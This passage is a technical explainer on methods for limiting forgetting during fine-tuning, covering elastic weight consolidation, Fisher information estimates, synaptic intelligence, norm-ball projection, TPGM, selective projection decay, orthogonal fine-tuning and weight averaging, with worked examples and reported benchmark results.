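The KL divergence is the average of log p_old − log p_new under the old model's probabilities, which is −δᵀE[s] − ½ δᵀE[S]δ. Probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so the slope of their sum is zero and E[s] = 0. Differentiating once more gives E[S] = −F. What remains is

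KL(old ‖ new) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

The EWC penalty therefore estimates how much the model's outputs on old inputs have changed, up to the factor λ and the omitted off-diagonal entries. Unlike the Laplace derivation, this argument does not require θ₀ to be a minimum of the old loss. A safety-trained model is probably not at such a minimum, but EWC still penalises departures from the starting model's behaviour.

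The estimate is accurate only for small changes in the weights. For example, a model that answers "yes" with probability 0.9, and whose single weight is the log-odds of "yes", has a Fisher information of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.85 changes the log-odds by 0.46, and the formula gives a divergence of 0.0096, close to the true 0.0109. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6 changes the log-odds by 1.79, and the formula gives 0.14, well below the true 0.23.

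### The two-weight model under EWC

In the two-weight model the old loss is ½(10a² + 0.1b²) and the new loss is ½(a + b − 1)². The old curvatures supply the importances, F = (10, 0.1). With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds a to the gradient for a, and 0.01b to the gradient for b, so training stops where

(a + b − 1) + a = 0 and (a + b − 1) + 0.01b = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a = 0.01b, and substituting that back gives b = 1/1.02. The solution is about (0.01, 0.98).

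| Method | a | b | Distance moved | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.26 |
| L2-SP, α = 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.32 |
| EWC, λ = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00005 | 0.049 |

EWC moved the weights farther than plain gradient descent did but caused about 26 times less forgetting. Nearly all of its movement was in b, where the old task's loss is almost flat.

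The result is also not very sensitive to λ. At λ = 1 the solution is (0.009, 0.90), with a new loss of 0.004 and an old loss of 0.041. At that value EWC minimises the exact sum of the two losses, as if it still had the old data, because the old loss here is exactly quadratic and contains no product of a and b. A real network's loss meets neither condition.

### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST, a series of tasks made from one set of handwritten digits. Each task applies a different fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image, so the tasks are equally hard but need different solutions. They trained a network with two hidden layers on three such tasks in turn. With plain gradient descent, accuracy on the first task fell steadily as the network trained on the later ones. A uniform L2 penalty slowed that fall considerably, but the network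 could no longer learn the second task properly. With EWC, it learned the later tasks well and stayed accurate on the first. On a longer series, error grew only modestly with EWC, but grew more with dropout and early stopping, the best earlier method.

"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" compared the Fisher matrices of pairs of tasks to see whether they used the same weights. When the tasks differed only in the shuffling of a small central square of pixels, they relied on similar weights throughout the network. When they differed in the shuffling of nearly the whole image, they used separate weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output.

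Shuffled pixels require large changes in the early layers, which a uniform penalty impedes. A network that already recognises photographs can reuse most of its features for new ones, which may explain why Fisher weighting added so little to L2-SP when Li, Grandvalet and Davoine tested it on photographs.

The second experiment used Atari games. The agent was a deep Q-network, which learns to estimate from the screen how much reward each joystick action will bring. It played ten games in random order and returned to earlier ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or above, so the highest possible total was 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, meaning the agent never retained more than about one game. With EWC it learned to play several, though it scored lower than ten separate networks would have. The penalty was only one part of the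 system, which also had a module for recognising the current game, a separate short-term memory for each game and a few game-specific parameters.

To find out why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a single game, Breakout, and added random noise to its weights. Noise spread equally over all weights damaged play the most. Noise weighted by the inverse Fisher, which falls mainly on weights with low Fisher information, did less damage, so the Fisher estimate does carry information about importance. But noise confined to directions that the estimate predicted would not affect the output did as much damage as the inverse-Fisher noise. The estimate understated the importance of some weights, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered the method's main limitation.

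Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title as the original, confirmed that EWC forgets less than plain training or a uniform penalty on permuted digits, and found the same on rotated digits. EWC sometimes did slightly worse on later tasks. They could not reach the original accuracy, and over ten permuted tasks EWC clearly helped only the first. They also found a problem with the original early-stopping rule, which monitors error on all tasks so far. On most tasks, it stopped training after two passes through the data because the network had begun to forget, even though it had not yet overfitted.

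### Correlated weights

A diagonal penalty treats each weight as if its effect did not depend on the others, so it can prevent changes that would not harm the old task. Suppose the old loss in the two-weight model were 5(a − b)². Raising a and b equally would leave it at zero, so (0.5, 0.5) would do both tasks perfectly. But the diagonal of the Hessian is (10, 10), and with λ = 1 diagonal EWC stops at (0.083, 0.083), where the new loss is still 0.35.

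If the old loss were 5(a + b)², the diagonal approximation would protect the weights too little. Moving both weights by 0.1 would raise the old loss by 0.2, but the approximation predicts a rise of 0.1. If n weights all pushed the output in the same direction by equal amounts, the actual rise would be n times the predicted one.

This second case occurs in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model small enough that they could compute its whole Fisher matrix. At the noisier steps, the gradients from different images pointed in almost the same direction, so one direction accounted for most of the curvature. The diagonal missed nearly all of it. Its error was close to 1 at every step they tested, on a scale where 0 is a perfect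 copy of the matrix and 1 is the error from using a matrix of zeros.

Wang and colleagues replaced EWC's diagonal penalty with a penalty on movement along the average gradient, which takes no more computation. On its own, the new penalty did not help: forgetting was about as bad as with diagonal EWC, and slightly worse on handwritten digits. It helped a good deal when combined with a form of replay in which the model learns to match its previous version on images that version generated. When the model learned 20 groups of ImageNet classes in succession, image quality on earlier groups fell by 46.2 points with replay alone, 25.8 with diagonal EWC added and 15.2 with the new penalty added instead, as measured by a standard distance between generated and real images. On the three smaller data sets, adding diagonal EWC to replay made forgetting slightly worse.

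Wang and colleagues conclude that the solutions to their tasks barely overlap, so a penalty has no shared region to steer the weights towards until replay creates one. Poor tuning might also explain their results, because they used a penalty strength of 15,000 throughout, and two different penalties are unlikely to work best at the same strength.

*Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) offers a more general fix. For a single example, the curvature linking two weights in the same layer is the product of two numbers, one depending only on the layer's inputs and the other only on its outputs. The layer's table of curvatures is therefore a Kronecker product of two much smaller tables. The method averages each small table over the data and stores the pair. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights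 and a trillion pairwise curvatures, but its two small tables hold a million entries each. The method still ignores links between layers, and averaging the tables separately is an approximation.

They trained a small network on 50 permuted versions of the digits. With the Kronecker-factored penalty, its average accuracy stayed above 90%, almost as good as training on all the data together and well above any diagonal method. The best λ was 3, fairly close to the natural value of 1. Loke and colleagues used values of 10,000 to 20,000 with a diagonal penalty on tasks of equal size. Values so far above 1 suggest that the approximation was poor or the Fisher estimate was on the wrong scale. On a sequence of five different image data sets, average final accuracy was 85.3% with Kronecker factors and 83.0% with ordinary EWC. Most of the difference came from the last two data sets, which ordinary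 EWC had more trouble learning.

In 2024, *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* applied both kinds of penalty to pretrained models while training only a small share of the weights. It describes the Kronecker version as the more accurate approximation of the loss.

### More than two tasks

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues add a second penalty, so that one pulls the weights toward their values after task A and the other toward their values after task B. Huszár showed that this counts task A twice. The weights after task B already reflect a penalty for leaving task A's solution, so a penalty for moving away from them includes the one for task A.

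A single weight is enough to show the effect. Suppose task A's loss has its minimum at 0 and task B's at 3, both with curvature 1. Training on B with λ = 1 ends at 1.5, which minimises the sum of the two losses. The two separate penalties, centred on 0 and 1.5, together pull towards 0.75, which favours the older task. Huszár's correction uses a single penalty centred on the latest weights, with the Fisher values of all earlier tasks added together. This penalty pulls towards 1.5 with strength 2, as the sum of the two old losses does. It also needs less storage, because it keeps one set of weights and one running total of Fisher values instead of separate weights and Fisher values for every task.

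The correction makes less difference in practice than the quality of the curvature estimate. Huszár notes that tuning λ separately for each task can hide the bias. On the five image data sets, Ritter and colleagues got 83.0% accuracy with separate diagonal penalties and 82.7% with a single one, although the single penalty did better over 50 permuted tasks. For an assistant that has gone through pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training, the corrected version is more practical because it needs only the final weights as its centre. It still needs a Fisher estimate that covers every stage worth protecting.

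### Estimating the Fisher information

The definition doesn't specify how to average over inputs and outputs, and van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found several incompatible versions in use under the same name. The exact version calculates a separate gradient for every possible output of every old example. This is practical with ten classes, but a language model with 100,000 possible next tokens would need 100,000 gradients for each token it predicts. A faster version draws one output at random from the model's probabilities, which gives the right answer on average.

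The empirical Fisher uses the correct label from the data instead. The two agree if the model's probabilities match the data, but not if the model is over- or underconfident. In the yes/no model, suppose the correct answer is always "yes" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9. The true Fisher information is 0.09, while the empirical version is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. Optimisation researchers have advised against using the empirical version in optimisation, but it remains common in EWC.

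The crudest version averages the gradients of a batch of examples before squaring. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −3, the average of the squares is 9, but the square of the average is 0. PyTorch, a standard neural network library, returns only the combined gradient of a batch by default, which is probably why this shortcut spread. The popular continual-learning libraries Avalanche and PyCIL use it, so van de Ven thinks it may be the most common version.

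He compared the versions on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of small photographs into five two-class tasks, and tuned λ separately for each version. The table shows average final accuracy over 30 runs.

| Fisher estimate | Accuracy (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all old examples | 84.9 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 old examples | 84.6 | 668 |
| One sampled output per example | 83.8 | 817 |
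| Empirical | 83.3 | 817 |
| Empirical, batches | 83.4 | 667 |
| No EWC | 69.5 | 627 |

Every version of EWC improved accuracy by about 14 points or more, and the versions differed from each other by at most 1.6 points. Each accuracy has a standard error of around 0.7 points, so their ranking is less certain than the benefit of using EWC. On an easier benchmark made from handwritten digits, all five versions reached about 99% accuracy.

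The versions differed much more in the λ they needed, with the batched estimate requiring a value orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Averaging would produce this gap, because the gradients of different examples largely cancel near a minimum, and for 128 gradients the square of their average is roughly 128 times smaller than the average of their squares. A λ copied from another paper can therefore make EWC appear useless when the penalty is only too weak. When compute is limited, Van de Ven recommends computing the Fisher exactly on fewer examples, which took about as long as the batched estimate and did slightly better.

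### Synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses

Two related methods keep the form of the penalty but measure importance differently. Synaptic intelligence, from Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, measures it while the network is still learning the old task. At each step it multiplies a weight's gradient by the weight's movement, which gives that weight's contribution to the fall in the loss. The importance is the total contribution ω divided by the squared distance Δ that the weight moved overall:

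Ωᵢ = ωᵢ / (Δᵢ² + ξ)

The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. If a single weight moves a distance d to the minimum of a loss with curvature h, the loss falls by ½hd². Ω is therefore ½h, and the penalty Ω(θ − θ₀)² reproduces the old loss exactly.

Training on batches makes the gradients noisy, which inflates the totals, so Zenke and colleagues weaken the penalty to compensate. Synaptic intelligence doesn't require a separate pass over the old data, but it has to run during the original training, so a developer who downloads a finished model can't apply it.

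*Memory Aware Synapses* (2017) measures a weight's importance by how much the length of the network's output vector changes when the weight changes slightly. This requires no labels and works on any network after training. The measure is close to the square root of the Fisher information, so a weight with 10,000 times the Fisher information of another gets only about 100 times the importance. In *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020), the correlation between the measure and this square root was around 0.9 on permuted digits and almost 1 on photographs, and penalties built from either performed similarly.

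According to *Affect and Effect* (2026), the same analysis linked all three methods to the Fisher information, partly through the noise in the gradients. The success of one method is therefore not independent evidence for the others. The paper, which is about recognizing emotions from brain recordings, also cites evidence that such methods give up more new learning to retain old learning when the data are noisy or differ between tasks.

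### Confident predictions

Fisher information becomes very small when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. If the yes/no model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9999, its Fisher information is 0.0001. A shift large enough to bring that probability down to 0.5 has a KL divergence of 0.69, but the quadratic formula gives 0.004, about 160 times too little. The formula is accurate for small shifts, which hardly change a confident answer, but it fails for larger ones, and the penalty is too weak to prevent them.

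In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) attribute EWC's poor record mainly to the near-zero importance it assigns to weights when the model's predictions are confident and correct. They analyze the last layer of a classifier, which gives each class a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The importance of the weights behind class k contains the factor (pₖ − yₖ)², where pₖ is the probability of the class and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When a prediction is confident and correct, pₖ is close to yₖ for every class, so this factor is almost zero.

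Importances shrink by different proportions because the few examples on which the model is unsure dominate the average. A larger λ therefore cannot restore them all, and the weights that support the model's most confident predictions get the least protection.

Liu and Chang's remedy, EWC-DR, reverses the sign of every logit when calculating importance, but leaves the network unchanged. Suppose there are ten classes, with a logit of 8 for the correct class and 0 for each of the others. The correct class has a probability of 0.997 and a factor of about 0.000009. Reversing the signs lowers its probability to nearly zero and raises its factor to nearly 1, while each wrong class has a factor of about 0.012. The penalty then mainly protects the weights that contribute to the correct answer.

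They also argue that memory aware synapses protects too much, because it gives high importance to any class with a large logit of either sign, even though a strongly negative logit contributes almost nothing to the final probabilities. Reversal does not always avoid this problem. If one of the wrong classes in the example had a logit of −8, its reversed probability would be 0.997, and its weights would get almost as much protection as those of the correct class.

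The largest gains came in class-incremental learning, where one output layer has to tell apart all the classes seen so far without stored examples. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the network learned 50 classes first and then the other 50 in ten groups of five. Its final accuracy was 5.8% with EWC, 13.7% with memory aware synapses and 58.9% with EWC-DR. When all 100 classes were split evenly into ten groups, the accuracies were 10.6%, 24.4% and 35.0%.

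In a test closer to ordinary fine-tuning, Liu and Chang fine-tuned ViLT, a pretrained model that handles images and text together, on four tasks in turn. Accuracy on the first task, answering questions about pictures, fell from 67.9% to 18.7% with EWC and by about half, from 67.7% to 33.6%, with EWC-DR. On the second, judging statements about pairs of photographs, it fell from about 73% to 52.1% with EWC and 66.5% with EWC-DR. Both versions learned the last task about equally well, at 59.3% and 59.4%, so EWC-DR's better retention did not come from learning less.

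Part of the gap may come from the baseline. Liu and Chang built their class-incremental experiments on PyCIL, one of the libraries that square batch gradients, and their analysis uses the empirical Fisher. In the ten-class example, the true Fisher has a factor of p(1 − p) = 0.003 for the correct class, about 330 times the empirical value. Computing the true Fisher exactly would therefore reduce the problem, though not remove it. The case for reversing the logits is empirical, because the resulting values no longer approximate a posterior precision or a KL divergence, which are the theoretical basis of EWC.

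### When the old data are unavailable

All of these estimates except synaptic intelligence require running data through the starting model. But the true Fisher and memory aware synapses don't require correct labels, so a developer can substitute other data, such as public text that resembles the pretraining data or text that the model generates. The sample may not need to be large, since van de Ven got almost as good results with 500 examples as with the full set, though on a far smaller network.

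The choice of proxy determines what the penalty protects. *Memory Aware Synapses* presents this as an advantage, because importance scores can be tailored to the abilities a user cares about. It is also a risk, because if the proxy text contains no dangerous requests, weights that matter only for refusing them will appear unimportant, and fine-tuning can change them with little penalty.

Importances can also come from the optimiser. At the end of the original training, Adam's running average v of each weight's squared gradient resembles a batched empirical Fisher. *Fishers for Free* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether v can replace the actual Fisher. This v comes from the original training run, unlike the v that distorts a proximity penalty during fine-tuning.

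| Importance used in EWC | Split digits (%) | Permuted digits (%) | Split CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | 99.6 | 94.6 | 76.0 |
| Adam's v, rescaled | 98.6 | 94.5 | 75.3 |
| Adam's v, not rescaled | 98.9 | 92.1 | 61.5 |

The recycled values performed within about a point of the Fisher on all three benchmarks. Loading them took less than a second, while computing the Fisher took roughly 20 minutes. The rescaling matters because v averages gradients before squaring them, which makes it too small. Without rescaling, the method lost 14 points on the hardest benchmark. Li, Dangel and colleagues suggest tuning λ from a starting point of its usual value multiplied by the number of examples one would have used to compute the Fisher.

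With Adam's usual settings, v reflects roughly the last thousand steps of training. For an assistant whose last stage was safety training, v would therefore mostly measure each weight's importance to that stage, and might be a poor measure of its importance to general knowledge from pretraining. EWC also needs twice as much extra memory as L2-SP, because it stores each weight's importance as well as its starting value. The bigger obstacle is that developers who release a model's weights rarely release the optimiser's state.

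## How can training be confined to a fixed neighbourhood of the starting weights?

L2-SP and elastic weight consolidation make it costly to move away from the starting weights, but neither sets a limit. If the new task pulls hard enough, the weights can still end up far away. A norm-ball constraint sets the limit itself:

‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ r

The developer chooses a radius r before training. While the weights are less than r away from their starting values, training is ordinary fine-tuning, with no pull towards the start. Once they reach that distance, they can move along the boundary or back inside it, but not farther out.

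The usual way to enforce the rule is projected gradient descent. The optimiser takes its normal step, to a point θ̃, and the program measures the distance d = ‖θ̃ − θ₀‖. If d is at most r, training continues from θ̃. If d is larger, the program keeps the direction of the update and shrinks its length to r:

θ ← θ₀ + (r/d)(θ̃ − θ₀)

This is the point in the ball closest to θ̃. Finding it requires a copy of θ₀, as L2-SP does.

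In the two-weight model, both weights start at 0 and the new loss is ½(a + b − 1)². With a radius of 0.354 and a learning rate of 0.2, the first step leads to (0.2, 0.2), at a distance of 0.28, inside the ball. The second leads to (0.32, 0.32), at a distance of 0.45, so the projection scales the weights back to (0.25, 0.25). Every later step leads to (0.35, 0.35), and the projection returns the weights to (0.25, 0.25). L2-SP with α = 2 also ends at this point.

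The two methods agree at (0.25, 0.25) because each cancels the slope of the new loss there, which is −0.5 for each weight. The penalty does this with a pull of 2 × 0.25, and the projection does it by undoing each outward step. When the new loss is convex, every penalty strength α has a matching radius, which is √2/(2 + α) in this example.

The ball also shares L2-SP's main weakness of not leading gradient descent to the better solution at (0, 1). Even if the ball is large enough to contain that point, gradient descent stops at (0.5, 0.5) and never reaches the boundary.

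### Why the equivalence is of little practical help

The matching radius depends on the new task, so nobody can calculate it from α before training. Suppose the new task required a + b = 3 instead of 1. L2-SP with α = 2 would then move the weights to (0.75, 0.75), three times as far as before, and the old loss would reach 2.84 instead of 0.32. The ball of radius 0.354 would still stop them at (0.25, 0.25), but the new loss would be 3.1, compared with 1.1 under L2-SP.

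A fixed radius therefore lets us calculate the maximum damage before training. By the curvature argument, the old loss can rise by at most ½ λ_max r², which is 0.625 in the example, whatever the new task. If we set a penalty strength instead, we can't calculate this limit until training is over.

The equivalence also assumes that training runs until the penalised loss stops changing. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, point out that developers usually stop when accuracy levels off. In their runs with a distance penalty on pictures of pets, accuracy levelled off well before the training loss did. If training stops at that point, the weights are not guaranteed to lie within the radius that the theory assigns to the penalty. They also found that many layers trained with projection ended exactly on the boundary, while layers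 trained with the penalty showed no such clustering.

### Distance moved and accuracy on unseen examples

Gouk and colleagues arrived at the constraint through a bound on overfitting that uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit noise. It is calculated by giving each training example a random sign, +1 or −1, finding the model in the class whose outputs best match the signs, and averaging that match over many random assignments. A class that can match random signs can also memorise its training data, so low training loss is weak evidence that a model from that class will do well on unseen examples.

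Let Dⱼ be the distance that layer j may move, Bⱼ an upper limit on the size of its weights, and m the number of training examples. With probability at least 1 − p,

test loss ≤ training loss + K · (Σ Dⱼ/Bⱼ) · (Π 2Bⱼ) / √m + 3√(ln(2/p)/(2m))

The sum and the product run over the layers. K combines the number of classes, the steepness of the loss, and terms for the size and number of the inputs. The middle term is proportional to the distances, so halving every Dⱼ halves it, as would using four times as much data.

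The proof splits each layer's weights into the pretrained part and the part added by fine-tuning. The pretrained part was fixed before the new data arrived, so on average it matches random signs no better than chance. Only the added part can memorise the new data, and it can memorise more as it gets larger.

Gouk and colleagues prove the bound for two measures of size. The Frobenius norm is the Euclidean length of the matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The maximum absolute row sum (MARS) is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. If a layer's update has the rows (0.3, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), its MARS norm is 0.4 and its Frobenius norm is about 0.35.

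The choice of norm matters for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. Written as a full matrix, a convolutional layer has a row for each position, and each filter weight appears at most once per row. The MARS norm therefore does not depend on image resolution. The Frobenius norm includes every copy of the filter, so it is 10 times the filter's own Frobenius norm with 100 positions and 20 times with 400.

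On a small network for handwritten digits, the MARS bound was orders of magnitude tighter than the Frobenius bound. Gouk and colleagues still found every bound they tested too loose to guarantee a network's performance or to choose between models. This is partly because of the factor of 2 for each layer, which alone comes to about 10³⁰ in a network with 100 layers.

*Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks* (Li and Zhang, 2021) derives a second bound using PAC-Bayes theory. It adds random noise to both the pretrained and the fine-tuned weights and measures how much the two resulting distributions differ. If both are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence between them is ‖δ‖²/(2σ²), so the squared distance that L2-SP penalises appears here too. The bound on the gap between test and training loss grows roughly with √(Σ Dᵢ²/n), where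 n is the number of examples, multiplied by a factor that depends on layer size. The bound also includes a term for how much the loss rises when noise is added to the fine-tuned weights.

Li and Zhang measured how far each layer of a ResNet-18 moved during fine-tuning on seven image tasks. The early layers moved much less than the late ones, so a single radius for all layers constrained only those near the output. They proposed radii that grow with depth, Dᵢ = D·qⁱ⁻¹ with q above 1, which constrain the early layers too and give a smaller Σ Dᵢ². Their full method improved average accuracy by 1.76%, but it also relabels training examples that appear to be mislabelled, so the radii may account for only part of the gain.

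Both bounds concern accuracy on unseen examples of the new task. Neither includes the loss on the old task, so they don't guarantee that the model keeps its old abilities. A distance-based bound doesn't distinguish an update that ruins the old task from a harmless one of the same length. Support for a link between distance and retention has to come from the curvature argument, with its assumptions, or from experiments.

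### Projection layer by layer

Gouk and colleagues project each layer separately after every optimiser step. They use the formula above for the Frobenius norm. For the MARS norm, they scale down each row's change from the starting weights if its absolute values sum to more than the radius. With a radius of 0.2, a change of (0.3, −0.1) becomes (0.15, −0.05). The closest permitted change is (0.2, 0), but finding it takes a sequential search that runs poorly on graphics processors.

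They tested both versions by fine-tuning a ResNet-101, pretrained on ImageNet, on seven new tasks. To keep tuning manageable, they used one radius for all the pretrained layers and another for the new output layer, and they ran 20 trials to choose the settings for each method. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for three of the tasks and the average over all seven. DELTA penalises changes in the network's internal features instead of its weights, and label smoothing trains on slightly softened labels.

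| Method | Aircraft | Faces | Caltech objects | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.8 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 71.4 |
| MARS penalty | 58.5 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 73.7 |
| L2-SP | 60.2 | 83.8 | 79.9 | 77.1 |
| DELTA | 60.4 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 77.6 |
| Label smoothing | 60.9 | 84.4 | 80.0 | 78.1 |
| Frobenius projection | 69.6 | 84.1 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| MARS projection | 72.0 | 88.8 | 79.1 | 80.9 |

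Projection beat the penalty on average for both norms. However, half of the Frobenius version's lead over L2-SP comes from the aircraft task, and L2-SP did better on Caltech. Adam may also have put the penalties at a disadvantage because it rescales their gradients, while projection is applied after Adam's update and keeps its full effect.

The advantage nearly vanished when Gouk and colleagues repeated the comparison with the set-up from the DELTA paper, which uses data augmentation and different tasks. MARS projection and L2-SP then scored 88.7% and 88.3% on dog breeds, 79.6% and 79.5% on birds, and 86.3% and 86.4% on food. The dog and bird tasks overlap with ImageNet. Gouk and colleagues suspect this explains why the scores are so close, since any method that stays near the pretrained weights would then do well.

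### A separate radius for each layer

Even a single radius is hard to choose, because the right scale is not known in advance. Choosing one per layer by trial and error is impractical, since a standard vision transformer has 154 groups of weights and just two options for each would give more than 10⁴⁵ combinations. *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning* (Tian, Dai and colleagues, 2023) instead learns the radii during training.

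TPGM starts with a very small radius for each layer. It alternates between taking an ordinary gradient step on the training data and, with the weights frozen, adjusting the radii by gradient descent on a separate validation set. The projected weights of a layer are θ₀ + r·u, where u is the direction in which the layer has moved, so the slope of the validation loss with respect to r is its slope along u. The radius therefore grows if moving farther along u would lower the validation loss, and shrinks if it would raise it. After each adjustment, TPGM projects each layer onto its new ball.

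The separate data are essential because a larger radius would nearly always lower the training loss. For linear models, Tian and colleagues prove a bound on test error with two opposing parts. Shrinking the update increases the error on directions that the training data cover, by an amount that depends on how far the pretrained weights are from ideal, while keeping more of it increases the error on directions that the data don't cover. More of the update should therefore be discarded when the pretrained weights are better.

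An image network from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, was fine-tuned to recognise 345 kinds of object in photographs, then tested on the same kinds of object in sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art. The table gives accuracy in per cent after fine-tuning on all the training photographs and on a tenth of them.

| Method | Photographs, all data | Other styles, all data | Photographs, 10% | Other styles, 10% |
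|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.9 | 34.2 | 57.4 | 19.1 |
| L2-SP | 82.1 | 38.3 | 61.4 | 23.0 |
| MARS, one strength for all layers | 77.2 | 28.2 | 52.5 | 16.3 |
| TPGM | 83.6 | 39.7 | 73.2 | 30.4 |

TPGM learned smaller radii for early layers than for late ones, and much smaller radii overall when data were scarce. On the small data set, freezing everything except the batch-normalisation layers did almost as well as TPGM, at 71.0% and 30.0%.

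The poor MARS result is hard to interpret. Tian and colleagues describe the method as projection but label it MARS-SP, which is Gouk and colleagues' name for the weaker penalty version. They also call the method very sensitive to tuning, and it performed about as well as L2-SP with a different pretrained network.

Accuracy on sketches is also only a partial test of forgetting, because it measures whether the model can still apply a skill outside the style of its new data, but not whether it retains skills unrelated to the new task. TPGM sets its radii with validation data from the new task, so it will let a layer move further from its starting weights whenever that helps the new task, even if an unrelated ability depends on that layer. The extra optimisation also takes time, and *LARGO* (2025) notes that relying on projection limits how well TPGM scales with parameter-efficient methods such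 as LoRA.

### Restraint only when the gradient calls for it

Selective projection decay (SPD) replaces the radius with a test, which it applies to each layer at every step. Let g be the gradient of the new loss for that layer and δ the layer's update so far. SPD pulls the layer back only if

gᵀδ > 0

The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss, so a positive gᵀδ means that moving farther in the direction already travelled would raise the loss on the new task. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* derives this test by treating the penalty strength λ as a trainable number. The slope of the new-task loss with respect to λ is −η gᵀδ, where η is the learning rate. When gᵀδ is positive, this slope is negative, so a stronger pull towards the starting weights would also reduce the new-task loss.

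SPD pulls a layer back in proportion to how much the last step increased its distance from the starting weights. Suppose a step takes a layer from a distance of 1.0 to 1.1. With λ = 1, SPD returns it to 1.0, projecting it onto a ball whose radius is the previous distance. With λ = 0.5 it ends at 1.05, and with λ = 2 it ends at 0.9. If the step brought the layer closer to its starting weights, SPD makes no correction. Because λ is relative to the increase in distance, a value near 1 is a reasonable first guess for any model, whereas no single radius or L2-SP α is.

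SPD uses no information about the old task. In the two-weight model, every step from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) in the direction already travelled lowers the new loss, so with small steps the condition never holds. SPD therefore ends exactly where ordinary gradient descent does, with an old loss of 1.26. In real training the condition sometimes holds, because gradients from small batches are noisy and momentum carries the weights past low points. When it does, SPD removes movement that the new task didn't need.

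That can be a substantial share. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* reports a sweep over many strengths of both SPD and L2-SP for a CLIP model fine-tuned on clip art. These three runs come from the sweep, with accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Distance from θ₀ | Clip art | Other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 0.59 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
| L2-SP | 0.34 | 78.9 | 41.1 |
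| SPD | 0.34 | 80.7 | 45.3 |

No strength of L2-SP raised accuracy on other styles above 41.8%, and the strongest settings sharply reduced both scores. Among the SPD runs, accuracy on other styles fell as distance from the starting weights grew (correlation −0.96), which the paper takes as support for staying close. But in the table, SPD and L2-SP moved the weights equally far and still differed by four points, so distance alone can't explain the gain, and it must also matter which layers moved and when.

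With LoRA, the trained matrices are themselves the update, so SPD pulls them towards zero.

### A limit on rotation

A radius can also limit something other than the raw difference between weights. In *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that Euclidean distance alone doesn't capture how much of a model's pretrained knowledge survives. They hold that the angles between the weight vectors of a layer's neurons carry much of that knowledge. Their method freezes the pretrained matrix W₀ and learns a rotation R for each layer, so the new weights are RW₀. Rotating these vectors together preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

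A large rotation can still take the weights a long way. The constrained version, COFT, therefore adds the condition

‖R − I‖ ≤ ε

where I is the identity matrix, meaning no rotation. COFT builds R from a second matrix Q by the formula R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹, which yields a rotation whenever Q equals minus its own transpose. For small Q, R is close to I + 2Q, so a limit on R amounts to a limit on Q. Training starts at Q = 0 and uses projected gradient descent to keep Q inside a ball around zero. Because a rotation by a small angle moves a long vector farther than a short one, the limit applies to movement relative to the size of the weights.

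Qiu and colleagues used a few photographs to adapt the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw a particular subject, such as one person's cat. After 2,000 training steps, ordinary fine-tuning with a small learning rate began to produce collapsed images, and a LoRA model drew yellow fur when the prompt asked for a yellow shirt. Models trained with either rotation method still followed the prompt.

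The radius added little measurable benefit. For resemblance to the subject, COFT scored 0.630 and the unconstrained version 0.632, against 0.613 for LoRA. For matching a given layout of objects, the scores were 26.9 and 27.1, against 23.0 for LoRA. Most of the measured benefit therefore comes from restricting the update to rotations. Qiu and colleagues also report that COFT trains more stably, and that with a suitable ε the learning rate and number of steps need little tuning.

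### Averaging with the starting weights after training

A developer can also let training run freely and move the weights back afterwards. If θ₁ are the fine-tuned weights and s is a number between 0 and 1, the averaged model is

θ = (1 − s)θ₀ + sθ₁

Averaging the starting and fine-tuned weights, with a weight of s on the fine-tuned ones, gives a model whose distance from the start is s times that of the fine-tuned model, so averaging is a single projection at the end of training. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) named the method WiSE-FT and recommends s = 0.5 when no better value is known.

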